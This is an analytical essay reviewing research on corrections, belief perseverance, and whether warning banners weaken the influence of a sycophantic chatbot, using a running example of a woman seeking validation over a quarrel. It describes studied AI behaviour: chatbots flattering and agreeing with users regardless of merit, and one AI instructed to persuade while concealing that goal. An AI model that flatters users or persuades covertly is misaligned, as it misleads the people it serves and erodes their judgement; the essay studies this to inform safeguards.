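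The reply also points out that studies in which a correction failed seem to be missing from the published record, as do studies in which little influence remained after a correction. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the failures, and those who study persistence may not publish results that show little of it. The published averages for the effect of corrections and for the influence that remains are therefore both probably too large.

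### Competing explanations

The oldest explanation, from the theory of mental models, is that people prefer a wrong account to one with a gap. This fits the result with the hockey players, who gave students a replacement for the elderly passengers. But in 2018 Connor Desai and Reimers could not show that telling readers arson had caused the warehouse fire worked better than the correction alone, although their groups of 21 and 25 people were too small to rule it out. Johnson and Seifert found in 1999 that asking readers to think up other causes themselves did not make a retraction more effective. If that result carries over to chatbots, a prompt telling users to consider other explanations may achieve little unless it supplies one.

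On this account, a false claim should be hardest to remove when other details depend on it. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this holds for impressions of people. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them trivial. In one experiment, they read that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and then that he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist. A later statement withdrew the claim about the affair. Each of the three experiments used a different accusation. Participants fully discounted the withdrawn accusation in two of them, but in the other it still influenced their impression of John.

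An accusation therefore won't necessarily last just because it fits the story. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that fitting what people already believed may matter more. In earlier work, a false claim that a politician had taken money from a convicted felon lingered only among people who supported the other party, whereas nobody had any prior opinion of John.

A second explanation is that the false claim and its correction both remain in memory, but the false claim comes to mind quickly because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes effort. This would explain why corrections weaken over a week. It can also explain why people who remember the retraction when asked about it may still fail to think of it while answering a different question.

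Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news stories. In one, the first part said that someone had deliberately lit a bushfire. The second part either did not correct this, said that lightning had started the fire, or reminded readers of the original report before saying that lightning was the cause. Readers spent longer on the second part when it contained a correction, even allowing for its length, so they do not seem to skim past corrections.

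The reminder made the correction more effective. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly their answers reflected the false cause, students scored 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with one, and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder. When asked about the cause, they mentioned that the story had changed in 53% of cases after a reminder and 32% without one. This favours explanations in which people have to connect the two versions. The scores don't show how much the false cause still influenced students, because every student had read it, and someone might agree that the government should do more to prevent arson whatever started this fire.

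Wong and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once and use them. If continued influence comes from failing to combine the correction with the original story, people with more working memory should be less prone to it. Wong and colleagues found no such link, although better readers were less prone. But the two halves of each working-memory test agreed poorly, so they could easily have missed a real link.

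A third explanation is that people have good reason to doubt the correction. Newspapers don't usually mention gas cylinders without a reason, and a correction that says only that there were none leaves readers wondering where the first report came from. They may reasonably give both reports some weight. In one of the stories that Prike and colleagues used, a football club's chairman denies that a player is missing a match because of a failed drug test, but a chairman might deny this even if it were true.

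Explaining how a false claim arose may not make its correction more effective. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse story to 365 people as a series of Twitter posts. Some corrections said only that the claim about paint and gas was false, while others added that it had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All of them reduced references to the false cause, but the researchers found no evidence that adding either explanation reduced them further. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

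In a study by Green and Donahue, readers learned that a report was inaccurate, either because its author had made it up or because of a mix-up. Readers thought worse of the author who had lied, but the report influenced their beliefs just as much in both cases. Similarly, labels on chatbots that agree with users have changed how people see the chatbots but not how much the chatbots influence them.

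Distrust also explains little of the minibus experiment's results. The researchers asked 17 of the students who had been warned and told that the passengers were hockey players whether they believed the correction. The ten who did mentioned elderly passengers 1.30 times on average, and the seven who doubted it or weren't sure mentioned them 1.29 times. That is too few students to settle the question, but it shows that people can accept a correction and still reason from the claim it withdrew.

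### Whether corrections backfire

The evidence mostly suggests that corrections don't strengthen the beliefs they are meant to correct. Some researchers have worried that they might, either by threatening people's worldview or by repeating the false claim until it feels familiar. If so, a notice on a chatbot could reinforce a false belief. Prike and colleagues ran three experiments, with 1,156 people in total, to look for the effect where familiarity should matter most, among people who first hear of a false claim from its correction. In the first two, corrections did not backfire, either immediately or after a week.

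The third experiment used stories chosen so that readers would be sceptical of the correction, and found mixed evidence that the correction backfired. So denying a claim unconvincingly seems riskier than repeating it. The eye-movement study is consistent with this, since its reminders repeated the false cause and reduced its influence.

### False feedback that outlives its exposure

In the warehouse story, people are told that a particular claim is false. A chatbot's disclaimer instead gives people reason to think the evidence for their belief is worthless. Research on belief perseverance fits the disclaimer better. *Enhancing misinformation correction* treats continued influence and belief perseverance as distinct effects, each with its own standard experiment.

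The classic study is *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), which reports two experiments, with 60 school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and were then told that they had done well or badly. In a thorough debriefing, the researchers explained that they had fixed the scores at random beforehand. Participants' opinions of their own ability nevertheless continued to reflect the false scores. The same thing happened to people who had only watched someone else do the task.

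Ross and colleagues point to biased explanation as a likely reason people go on using information they know was withdrawn. Someone told that she scored well at judging suicide notes may remember how well she understands her friends, and she still has that memory when she learns the score was fake. Her belief then rests on reasons the debriefing didn't address.

Some participants received a debriefing that also described belief perseverance itself, and this generally removed their false impressions of their own ability. Like the specific warning in the minibus experiment, this debriefing told people about a habit in their own thinking, as well as telling them the information was bad.

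In a later review, Greenspan and Loftus (2022) also conclude that standard debriefings generally fail to correct fully for several kinds of experimental manipulation. Researchers have since tried longer, more personal debriefings and ones that show how the false feedback worked. In a dissertation at Saarland University, Miketta found that debriefing did not undo the harm that false negative feedback had done to people's well-being. These studies extend the 1975 result more than they repeat it, and they provide less evidence on how reliably the fuller explanation works.

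Feelings can persist in the same way. In *Affective Perseverance*, Sherman and Kim (2002) taught people that certain Chinese characters had pleasant or unpleasant meanings, then told them the meanings were wrong. People kept the likes and dislikes they had formed. Similarly, a user might accept that a chatbot reassures everybody and still feel reassured.

### How far the comparison with an agreeing AI holds

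Readers of the warehouse story learn about the gas cylinders from the report and have no stake in them. The woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip already thought she had good reasons before she opened the chatbot. A disclaimer can at most return her to that earlier view, so she should still hold some of the belief afterward. If she remains fairly sure of herself, a researcher can't call that continued influence without knowing how sure she was beforehand, or how sure similar people are who never consulted a chatbot.

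The added confidence is probably harder to remove because the belief was her own. Corrections work better when they fit people's worldview, and much worse on real claims than on invented ones. But the corrections in those studies contradicted what people believed, while a banner only withdraws some of the support for a belief. That may make a banner easier to accept, but also easier to ignore.

The reasons she has built up are a better basis for expecting her belief to persist. In the 1975 experiments, people seem to have supplied their own reasons for a false score. An agreeing AI also supplies reasons, and it may repeat them several times in a long chat. Repetition, too, makes a correction less effective. Some of the reasons may be true. Her friend really has been difficult lately, and learning that the chatbot flatters people doesn't change that. The researchers in 1975 did not give participants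 arguments for believing their scores, so how much a chatbot's arguments add to perseverance is still unknown.

The comparison is weakest where there is no single statement to withdraw. Like the claim about the gas cylinders, the chatbot's claim that her friend would not have enjoyed the trip could turn out to be false and be corrected, but its judgment that her choice was reasonable is not that kind of claim. Experiments on continued influence nearly always include a retraction, so they don't show how people treat a judgment that nobody has retracted and that may be right.

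Other findings suggest that the AI's influence might be easier to undo than a false cause. She had an account of the quarrel before she asked the chatbot, so taking away its approval leaves no gap in that account. She also sees the banner while she reads, whereas most of the corrections in these experiments came later. And a quarrel is largely about what people are like, and two of the three experiments on John found no continued influence on judgments of that kind. That result may not apply to her, though, because John was a stranger and she already has an opinion of her friend.

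Time may matter more than any of this. If corrections lose their effect because people stop thinking of them, a banner should lose its effect too, perhaps faster, since it contains nothing about the trip. When the woman next tells someone about the quarrel, she will probably go over her reasons again, but nothing in the story will remind her of the banner.

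## Do warnings weaken the influence of an agreeing AI?

Warnings that a chatbot may agree too readily make people trust it a little less, but researchers have not shown that they reliably change what people believe about the matter they discussed. The warnings may have no effect on those beliefs, or a small one. The experiment behind the banner in the running example can't distinguish between these possibilities, because its confidence intervals include a small benefit.

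### Three banners above a real quarrel

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 2,610. All of them talked to the same agreeing AI about a real dispute. About a quarter saw no banner. The others saw the plain notice ("This chatbot is AI, not human"), the shorter warning from the running example, or a longer warning that added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

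The table shows each banner's effect (*d*) compared with no banner. The last two rows are the influence measures, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Plain notice | Shorter warning | Longer warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of its replies | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
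| Quality of its replies | no clear change | no clear change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Would use it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| I was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willing to repair things | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

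Nine of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant, and in all nine, people who saw one of the two warnings rated the AI lower. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the loss of trust is probably real, although some of the results only just passed the threshold. The loss is also small. With a *d* of −0.11, a random person from the group without a banner would rate the AI as more objective than a random person from a warned group about 53% of the time.

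The sentence about harm seems to have added little. People who read it trusted the AI about as much as people who read the shorter warning, and were no more willing to repair the relationship. Neither warning changed how much people felt understood and cared for.

Both warnings slightly lowered people's ratings of how much they were in the right. The drop was around 0.13 or 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, if the ratings had the same spread (about 1.6 points) as in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. Willingness to repair the relationship barely changed. The researchers had told the AI not to suggest actions such as apologising unless the user asked about them. Many people may therefore have finished the chat without discussing an apology, and the banner gave them no reason to make one.

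### What the confidence intervals leave open

Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that the banners would not meaningfully reduce the AI's influence. They decided in advance that a result would support this prediction only if its interval excluded an improvement of *d* = 0.15. A lower rating on the question about feeling in the right counts as an improvement, because the AI encourages that feeling.

Every interval includes zero, so no result counts against the prediction, but only some support it. For willingness to repair, the intervals extend to improvements of only 0.14 for the plain notice and 0.09 for the longer warning, which supports the prediction. The interval for the shorter warning reaches 0.17, so that result is inconclusive. For being in the right, the intervals reach 0.19 for the shorter warning and 0.20 for the longer one, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible for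 both. The interval for the plain notice reaches 0.15, almost exactly the cutoff for a worthwhile benefit.

Three of the four results for the sycophancy warnings were inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. In the abstract, they write that labelling the AI as sycophantic does "not reliably reduce" its influence, which fits these results. They also write that none of the labels reduced people's susceptibility to the advice, but the intervals are too wide to support that.

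Combining the two warned groups gives a rough idea of what more data might show. If the groups were of equal size, people who read either warning felt slightly less in the right (*d* of about −0.085, interval roughly −0.18 to 0.01). This is still compatible with no effect, but a small reduction fits the data better. The same calculation for willingness to repair gives an improvement of about 0.025, with an upper limit near 0.12. So the warnings probably did not improve people's intentions by a worthwhile amount, but the effect on how people judged themselves remains uncertain.

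A larger experiment could settle the question. It would need about 2,450 people in each group, nearly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.08. An effect that small might matter for a banner shown to millions of people, since the banner costs almost nothing, but no individual user would notice the difference.

The contrast between perception and influence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. Under the shorter warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and the sense of being in the right fell by 0.08. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each rating with the group that saw no banner. To show that a warning changes opinions of the AI more than beliefs about the quarrel, they would also have had to compare the two effects with each other. Only moral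 trust, which fell by 0.18, dropped noticeably more than the sense of being in the right.

### How much influence there was to remove

All four groups talked to the agreeing AI, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence a warning removes. That share depends on how much the AI had influenced people in the first place, which other experiments have measured in different ways.

In the live chat, people who talked to an agreeing AI felt more in the right than people who talked to a disapproving one (*d* ≈ 0.6). The estimated reduction of 0.09 from the warning is about 15% of that gap, and a reduction of 0.20, at the edge of the interval, is a third. But the disapproving AI probably caused some of the gap. If agreement alone had raised people's sense of being in the right by only 0.2, a reduction of 0.09 would be nearly half of the agreeing AI's influence, and 0.20 would be all of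 it. The same result could therefore come from a warning that has no effect or from one that removes all of that influence.

The more encouraging result has the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the warnings offset the inflated trust and perceived quality that an agreeing AI produces, but testing this requires a comparison with an AI that doesn't agree too much, and nobody in the experiment used one. In the live chat, agreement raised people's willingness to use the AI again by 0.61 points. If those ratings also had a spread of about 1.6 points, the shorter warning's *d* of −0.15 would equal a drop of 0.24 points, about two-fifths of that increase.

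Participants also rated their conduct only after the chat, so nobody can tell how much the AI changed their view or whether a warning restored it. Collecting ratings before the chat as well, and adding a group that talks to a neutral AI, would fix both problems.

Another difficulty is that some participants had probably behaved well. The researchers chose ambiguous kinds of dispute, and the warning was about agreement "even when you are wrong." Someone with good reason to think she was right could accept the warning and reasonably leave her rating unchanged. Ideally, a warning would lower the ratings only of people who had behaved badly. An average over both groups understates how well a warning works on the people who need it and conceals any harm to people who had no reason to doubt themselves.

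### Warning labels in political discussions

In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) studied warning labels in political discussions with an agreeing AI. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, the labels did not reduce the AI's capacity to make people overconfident. A label is a much weaker treatment than full prebunking, despite the word "inoculating" in the title.

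The result matches that of the banner experiment, though it concerns a different kind of influence. Someone can become too sure of a political opinion without feeling any better about her own conduct. The labels may also have had little overconfidence to remove, since agreement raised people's certainty by only about four percentage points in the earlier political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

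### Sycophancy blindness

People often fail to see that an AI which agrees with them is biased. Rathje and colleagues found this in their political experiments, and their conclusion refers to people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in Hedrih). People can also miss excessive agreement when they are trying to get something done. Most of the 24 novices in a study by Bo and colleagues (2025) did not notice that the chatbot was agreeing with them too much.

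In the banner experiment, people shown one of the two sycophancy warnings saw the AI as less objective, but they felt almost as much in the right as people shown no banner. The warnings pointed out the AI's agreement, so this is weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that people are influenced only because they fail to notice the agreement.

Blindness could still be a cause, because the warnings probably removed only a little of it. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which leaves most people's opinion of the AI close to what it was. If opinion and influence are only loosely connected, a small change in opinion should change influence even less.

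People's opinion of an AI may be only weakly connected to how much it influences them. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots, people who trusted AI more were more likely to do what the chatbot steered them towards, but the correlation was only 0.22. If perceived objectivity and influence are linked to the same degree, and the whole link is causal, a drop of 0.11 in objectivity would reduce influence by about 0.02, which the banner experiment was far too small to detect. This is only a rough illustration, since the two studies measured different things and a correlation can exceed the causal effect behind it. But it shows that warnings could fail because they change people's opinion of the AI too little.

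An experiment could separate these possibilities by making some participants fully aware of the agreement, perhaps by letting them watch the AI take the other person's side just as readily. If the AI still influenced them, noticing the agreement would not be enough to prevent its influence.

### Labels that only identify the AI

Authorship labels state who wrote a message without describing any fault in it. Several experiments have tested them, and the results are sometimes more certain than those for sycophancy warnings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that Gallegos and colleagues (2026) labelled written messages about public policies as AI-generated and found that the labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

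Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a similar label in live conversations. They asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom for their attitude to one of 60 policies, had them chat with an AI that argued for the policy, and then asked again. The AI was a version of GPT-5.6 instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence while concealing that goal. One group saw no label, and another saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it.

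Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set their smallest effect of interest at 3.7 points (*d* = 0.15). The interval lies well inside that limit, so they can conclude that the label had no worthwhile effect. The sycophancy warnings would not pass this test for people's sense of being in the right, because even 90% intervals would reach about 0.17 and 0.18, beyond the limit of 0.15.

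Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But almost everyone already knew the information on it. When asked whom they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who had seen no label, answered that it was an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people without a label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

The plain notice in the banner experiment probably failed for the same reason. People who open a chatbot to discuss a quarrel already know that it isn't human. Even when people learn something from an authorship label, it may not affect what they believe. In the imagined quarrels Cheng and colleagues used, telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in the reply but did not detectably lower its influence.

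Unlike an authorship label, a sycophancy warning indicates which way the AI tends to err, so users can in principle adjust for it. The woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip can't tell from an authorship label whether the reply was too kind to her or too harsh. A warning that the AI tends to agree gives her reason to discount its approval but not its criticism. The failure of authorship labels is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy warnings, and the two need separate tests.

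Other information about an AI can greatly reduce its influence, so people don't simply ignore every notice about a chatbot. In the same live conversations, a third group also learned that the AI intended to persuade them and saw its instructions. This cut the AI's effect roughly in half. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar reduction with a short general warning about an AI that mostly argued against the user.

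### Flags on individual messages

The banners in these experiments stayed the same whether the AI was praising the user, speculating about the other person or making a reasonable point. A more specific remedy would flag particular messages. For example, when the chatbot tells the woman that her friend would probably not have enjoyed the trip, a note beside that sentence could point out that the chatbot has only her side of the story.

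Such flags might work better, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that labels applied by fact-checkers have reduced belief in false content. But those labels mark a particular claim that someone has found to be false. A flag for excessive agreement would usually mark a judgment that nobody has checked, so it would have less authority than a fact-checker's label, though it would be more precise than a banner.

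The closest test is again *AI Watchdog*, which studied dark patterns, design tricks that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. It divided 150 people into five groups. Some people received warnings during the conversation, just as a manipulative tactic appeared. The warnings made them less likely to comply, but these people did not flag more of the manipulation themselves or report being more aware of it afterwards.

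This is roughly the opposite of the banners' effect, which was clearest on people's opinion of the AI. It suggests that a warning can work by interrupting someone at the right moment, even if the person learns nothing lasting about the AI. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a rise in awareness. Complying with a manipulative request also differs from accepting that one behaved well, because a person can refuse a request, but there may be no single moment when she accepts a flattering judgment.

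Nobody appears to have tested message-by-message flags on an agreeing AI. Such a test would need to check whether users assume that unflagged messages are sound, a problem that banners don't have. If they do, an unflagged message that gives one-sided but true reasons could become more convincing than it would have been with no flags. People could also learn to ignore flags that often appear on harmless reassurance.

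### Long use and repeated warnings

The banner experiment lasted for a single conversation, so the published results offer little evidence about how people respond to a warning they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even their more successful disclosure may lose its effect as users get used to it. The same could happen to a warning about agreement, particularly if people mostly see it in conversations where it seldom applies, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets.

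Repeating a warning could also help. Someone who sees it over many conversations might notice that the AI has taken her side in every quarrel she has described, a pattern she couldn't see in a single conversation. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues was long enough to look for this effect, but it compared different kinds of AI and didn't test warnings.

Over time, warnings might also protect people by leading them to use the AI less. Both sycophancy warnings reduced how inclined people said they were to return to it. If the woman takes her next quarrel to another friend instead, the warning will have reduced the AI's influence on her even though it didn't change her mind about the first one. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not follow participants after the experiment, so we don't know whether those who had read a warning came back less often, or whom they asked instead.

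## Why does spotting flattery not cancel its effect?

Nobody knows for certain, but the best guess is that people can think less of an AI without thinking less of what it told them. There are at least four rival explanations. Researchers proposed most of them after warnings had worked less well than hoped, so fitting that result is only weak evidence for any of them. How directly each has been tested with chatbots matters more. For one explanation, researchers varied how much a chatbot agreed and asked people whether they had noticed. For another, the closest evidence is about patients and their doctors. Nobody has tested any of these five explanations by labeling an AI that agrees with its users.

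### Agreement that people don't notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, so the difference came from the chatbots' answers.

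Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Asked in interviews to compare them, 12 saw no difference, five mentioned differences in things like formatting or tone, and only seven described anything resembling agreement. Some students blamed themselves for what the chatbot did. One thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open enough. The woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip could easily make the same mistake. She told the story from her own side, so when the chatbot takes her side, she may conclude that she explained it well.

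The sycophancy warnings are a weak test of this explanation, because users who read that the AI "may agree" must still work out whether it is agreeing too much right now. Half of the students described overly agreeable chatbots from their everyday lives, so they would have learned nothing new from such a warning.

The agreeing chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, although those students were no more likely to spot the agreement, so something other than noticing it may have protected them. With 24 people, this difference could be due to chance. If it's real, experience may protect people through habits such as always asking for the downsides of an idea, which a couple of the students said they did.

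### Rating the AI and being moved by it

People may judge a speaker and absorb what the speaker says more or less separately. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain that feminism had gone too far, told it to maintain the opposite, or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views instead.

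Compared with the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI took that side, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. The AI without a position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Yet people found all three versions about equally persuasive. After conversations that a second AI identified as sycophantic from the transcripts, people felt better, thought the AI shared more of their views and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions had not moved detectably further.

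This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Frantzi and colleagues observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it. The standard error they report implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.54 to 0.44 points, wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the whole conversation with the AI that had no position. An average shift is also a poor measure of reinforcement, because agreement should push people on opposite sides in opposite directions. The researchers did check whether the effect depended on people's starting views, and found nothing significant. Finally, they counted an AI as sycophantic if it softened its disagreement until the user's view went unchallenged, whereas in the quarrel both tone and content favour the woman.

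If this explanation is right, a label can lower people's opinion of the AI without changing their belief, because the belief is based on what the AI said. The banner experiment showed roughly this pattern, which also fits the finding that one-sided facts did more than validation to make political views more extreme.

### An AI that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people experience an AI's unreliability instead of just labelling it unreliable. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with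 every student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

| Students' own answer to the fifth question | Shown the correct answer after each chat? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Evidence of error lowers trust a lot, as long as people find out the right answer each time. When they didn't, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. Even when they had been shown the right answers, most unsure students still followed an AI that had misled them four times in a row.

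Students who never saw the correct answers still had some sense of the AI's errors. In the experiment with unsure students, they rated how often the AI had said incorrect things at 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong, and 3.0 if it had always been right. Yet both groups followed its advice equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that this awareness may have been too faint to affect what people did. The voice study found a similar gap between awareness and behavior, but this experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned the errors at random.

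The instructions also included something very close to a disclaimer, with a warning that the adviser "may not always be correct" and a request to think critically. Every group in the chat conditions read this, so the experiments can't show how much it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to cancel the flattery's effect.

Flattery was the tactic that best predicted whether the AI persuaded someone. The odds of persuasion were about 1.8 times as high in conversations where the AI flattered the person, after adjusting for its other tactics. This is a correlation, and an AI may well compliment people who are already starting to agree, but flattery in its opening message also predicted persuasion.

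None of this tests agreement itself, because the AI argued an assigned position and often disagreed with the student. But it suggests why beliefs about quarrels are so hard to correct. Nobody shows the woman the correct answer after her chat. The closest she gets to feedback is her friend's reaction, and the chatbot has already given her a reason to dismiss that as oversensitive.

### Compliments people know are insincere

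Flattery can work on people who know it means nothing. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or plain feedback. The insincere-praise group knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the plain-feedback group did. They responded much like the sincere-praise group, though with about 14 people in each group, a fair-sized difference could have gone undetected. The computer was also very different from a chatbot that discusses your friendships.

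In a 2010 study at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense (HKUST, 2010). Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that readers overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes. But those who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than those who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people correct their first, pleasant reaction when they stop to think, but that the reaction itself persists.

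Flattery's effect can also return after a delay. When people chose between a coupon for a store that had flattered them and one for a store that hadn't, 54% of those who chose immediately took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If chatbots work the same way, a label should help most in the minutes after a chat and then fade, so a survey taken at the end of the conversation will overstate the label's benefit.

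This explanation accounts for people's feelings better than their beliefs. It fits the finding that the warnings didn't make people feel any less understood. But Chan and Sengupta measured how people felt about the flatterer, and the warnings did lower people's opinion of the flatterer here, the AI. Only the 1997 finding that people thought they had performed better concerns a belief about oneself.

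Chan and Sengupta also found that people were more susceptible to flattery after writing about a trait they wanted to change, and less so after writing about one they valued. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she treated a friend badly is probably closer to the first group, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Perhaps people do discount the AI's approval, just not by enough. The evidence here comes from human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with an adviser's help. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and some estimators learned of this. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who didn't.

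Estimators discounted the advice too little, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed their interest, partly to offset the discount they expected and partly because they felt the other person had fair warning. A banner above a chat shouldn't cause the same exaggeration, because a model that never receives the banner's text can't adjust its answers to it. A disclaimer should therefore work better for chatbots than disclosure did in the coin study, but users would still discount the answers too little.

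Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation that includes the coin experiment, explains why discounting is hard. The listener has to estimate how much the adviser's interest has biased the advice and then correct for it by that amount. People struggle to discount even numbers they know are meaningless. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year. Their guesses at the actual year then leaned towards that number. The woman may accept that she should discount "your choice was reasonable", but the banner doesn't show her by how much. On this account, a label should work better if it gives the size of the bias, for instance how often the chatbot sides with people whom others judge to be in the wrong.

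Later experiments found that disclosure can work, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that it worked because those experiments made the lying unrealistically obvious. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, many gave advice outside it, and feedback then exposed them. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the argument matches what Jones and colleagues found six years later. People stop following a bad adviser when they can see the right answer, which a warning about bias doesn't provide.

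One problem with disclosure is that patients and clients sometimes follow advice they distrust because ignoring it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker note that this pressure eases when people can ignore the advice unobserved. It may therefore be milder with chatbots, since users don't have to save face in front of them.

### Other people's chatbots

People tend to believe that persuasion works better on others than on themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. If this applies to labels, the woman would read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still think this one was right about her. This explanation is plausible, but it is the least tested of the five.

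The closest finding comes from 1998 research, cited by Cain, in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that they affected their own doctor. These people were exempting their adviser, though, not themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the students who noticed a difference between the chatbots did not say whether it had affected their own work. People who are flattered generally like the flattery much more than onlookers do.

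If people think flattery sways others but not them, a label should describe how it can affect the user's own thinking as well as how the AI tends to behave. The specific warning in the minibus experiment and the fuller debriefing in 1975 both did something like this, and both worked better than telling people only that the information was bad. The sycophancy banners described only what the AI might do and the harm that could follow.

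### An experiment that would tell them apart

All five explanations predict that a short banner will do little, so another banner experiment won't separate them. A better experiment would vary both the warning and the kind of approval the AI gives. Each participant would talk to an agreeing AI about a real quarrel with a friend. Some would get no warning, some would get the banner, and some would watch the same AI hear the friend's version and take the friend's side. In each group, the AI would give half the participants approval alone and the other half approval with reasons. Participants would rate their own conduct in the quarrel before the chat, right after it, and three days later. They would also estimate how much the AI had swayed them and how much it would sway somebody else.

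| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| People miss the agreement | Watching the AI switch sides removes its influence. The banner doesn't. |
| Content works apart from the speaker | Watching the switch lowers opinions of the AI, but people who received reasons stay just as sure of themselves. |
| Pleasant feelings survive correction | Approval works even without reasons. Its influence drops after the switch and returns within three days. |
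| People discount too little | The banner and the switch each remove part of the influence, and the remainder is similar with and without reasons. |
| People exempt themselves | People expect the AI to sway others more than themselves, and those with the widest gap benefit least from the banner. |

More than one of these could be true. If the AI raises people's sense of being in the right by a *d* of only 0.2, and watching it switch sides removes half of that, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of its six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between any two of them. The total would be more than 9,000 people, over three times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for the banners.

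## Could a rational user who knows the AI flatters discount it?

A rational user could, in principle, discount most of the flattery. People may fail to allow for flattery because they miss it, enjoy it or underestimate it. A mathematical model can remove these failings by replacing the person with an ideal reasoner. In simulations, ideal reasoners who know that a chatbot may flatter them are much harder to mislead than those who don't, although a flattering chatbot still misleads them more often than an impartial one. A warning therefore contains useful information, but using it takes a calculation that few people could do in their heads.

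### How far a "yes" should move a belief

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest when confidence is written as odds. Confidence of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose the woman who left her friend out of the weekend trip is 60% sure that the friend would not have enjoyed it. (The numbers here are invented.) She asks an impartial adviser, who says "yes" with probability 0.8 if she is right and 0.2 if she is wrong. A "yes" is four times as likely if she is right, so hearing one raises her odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86%.

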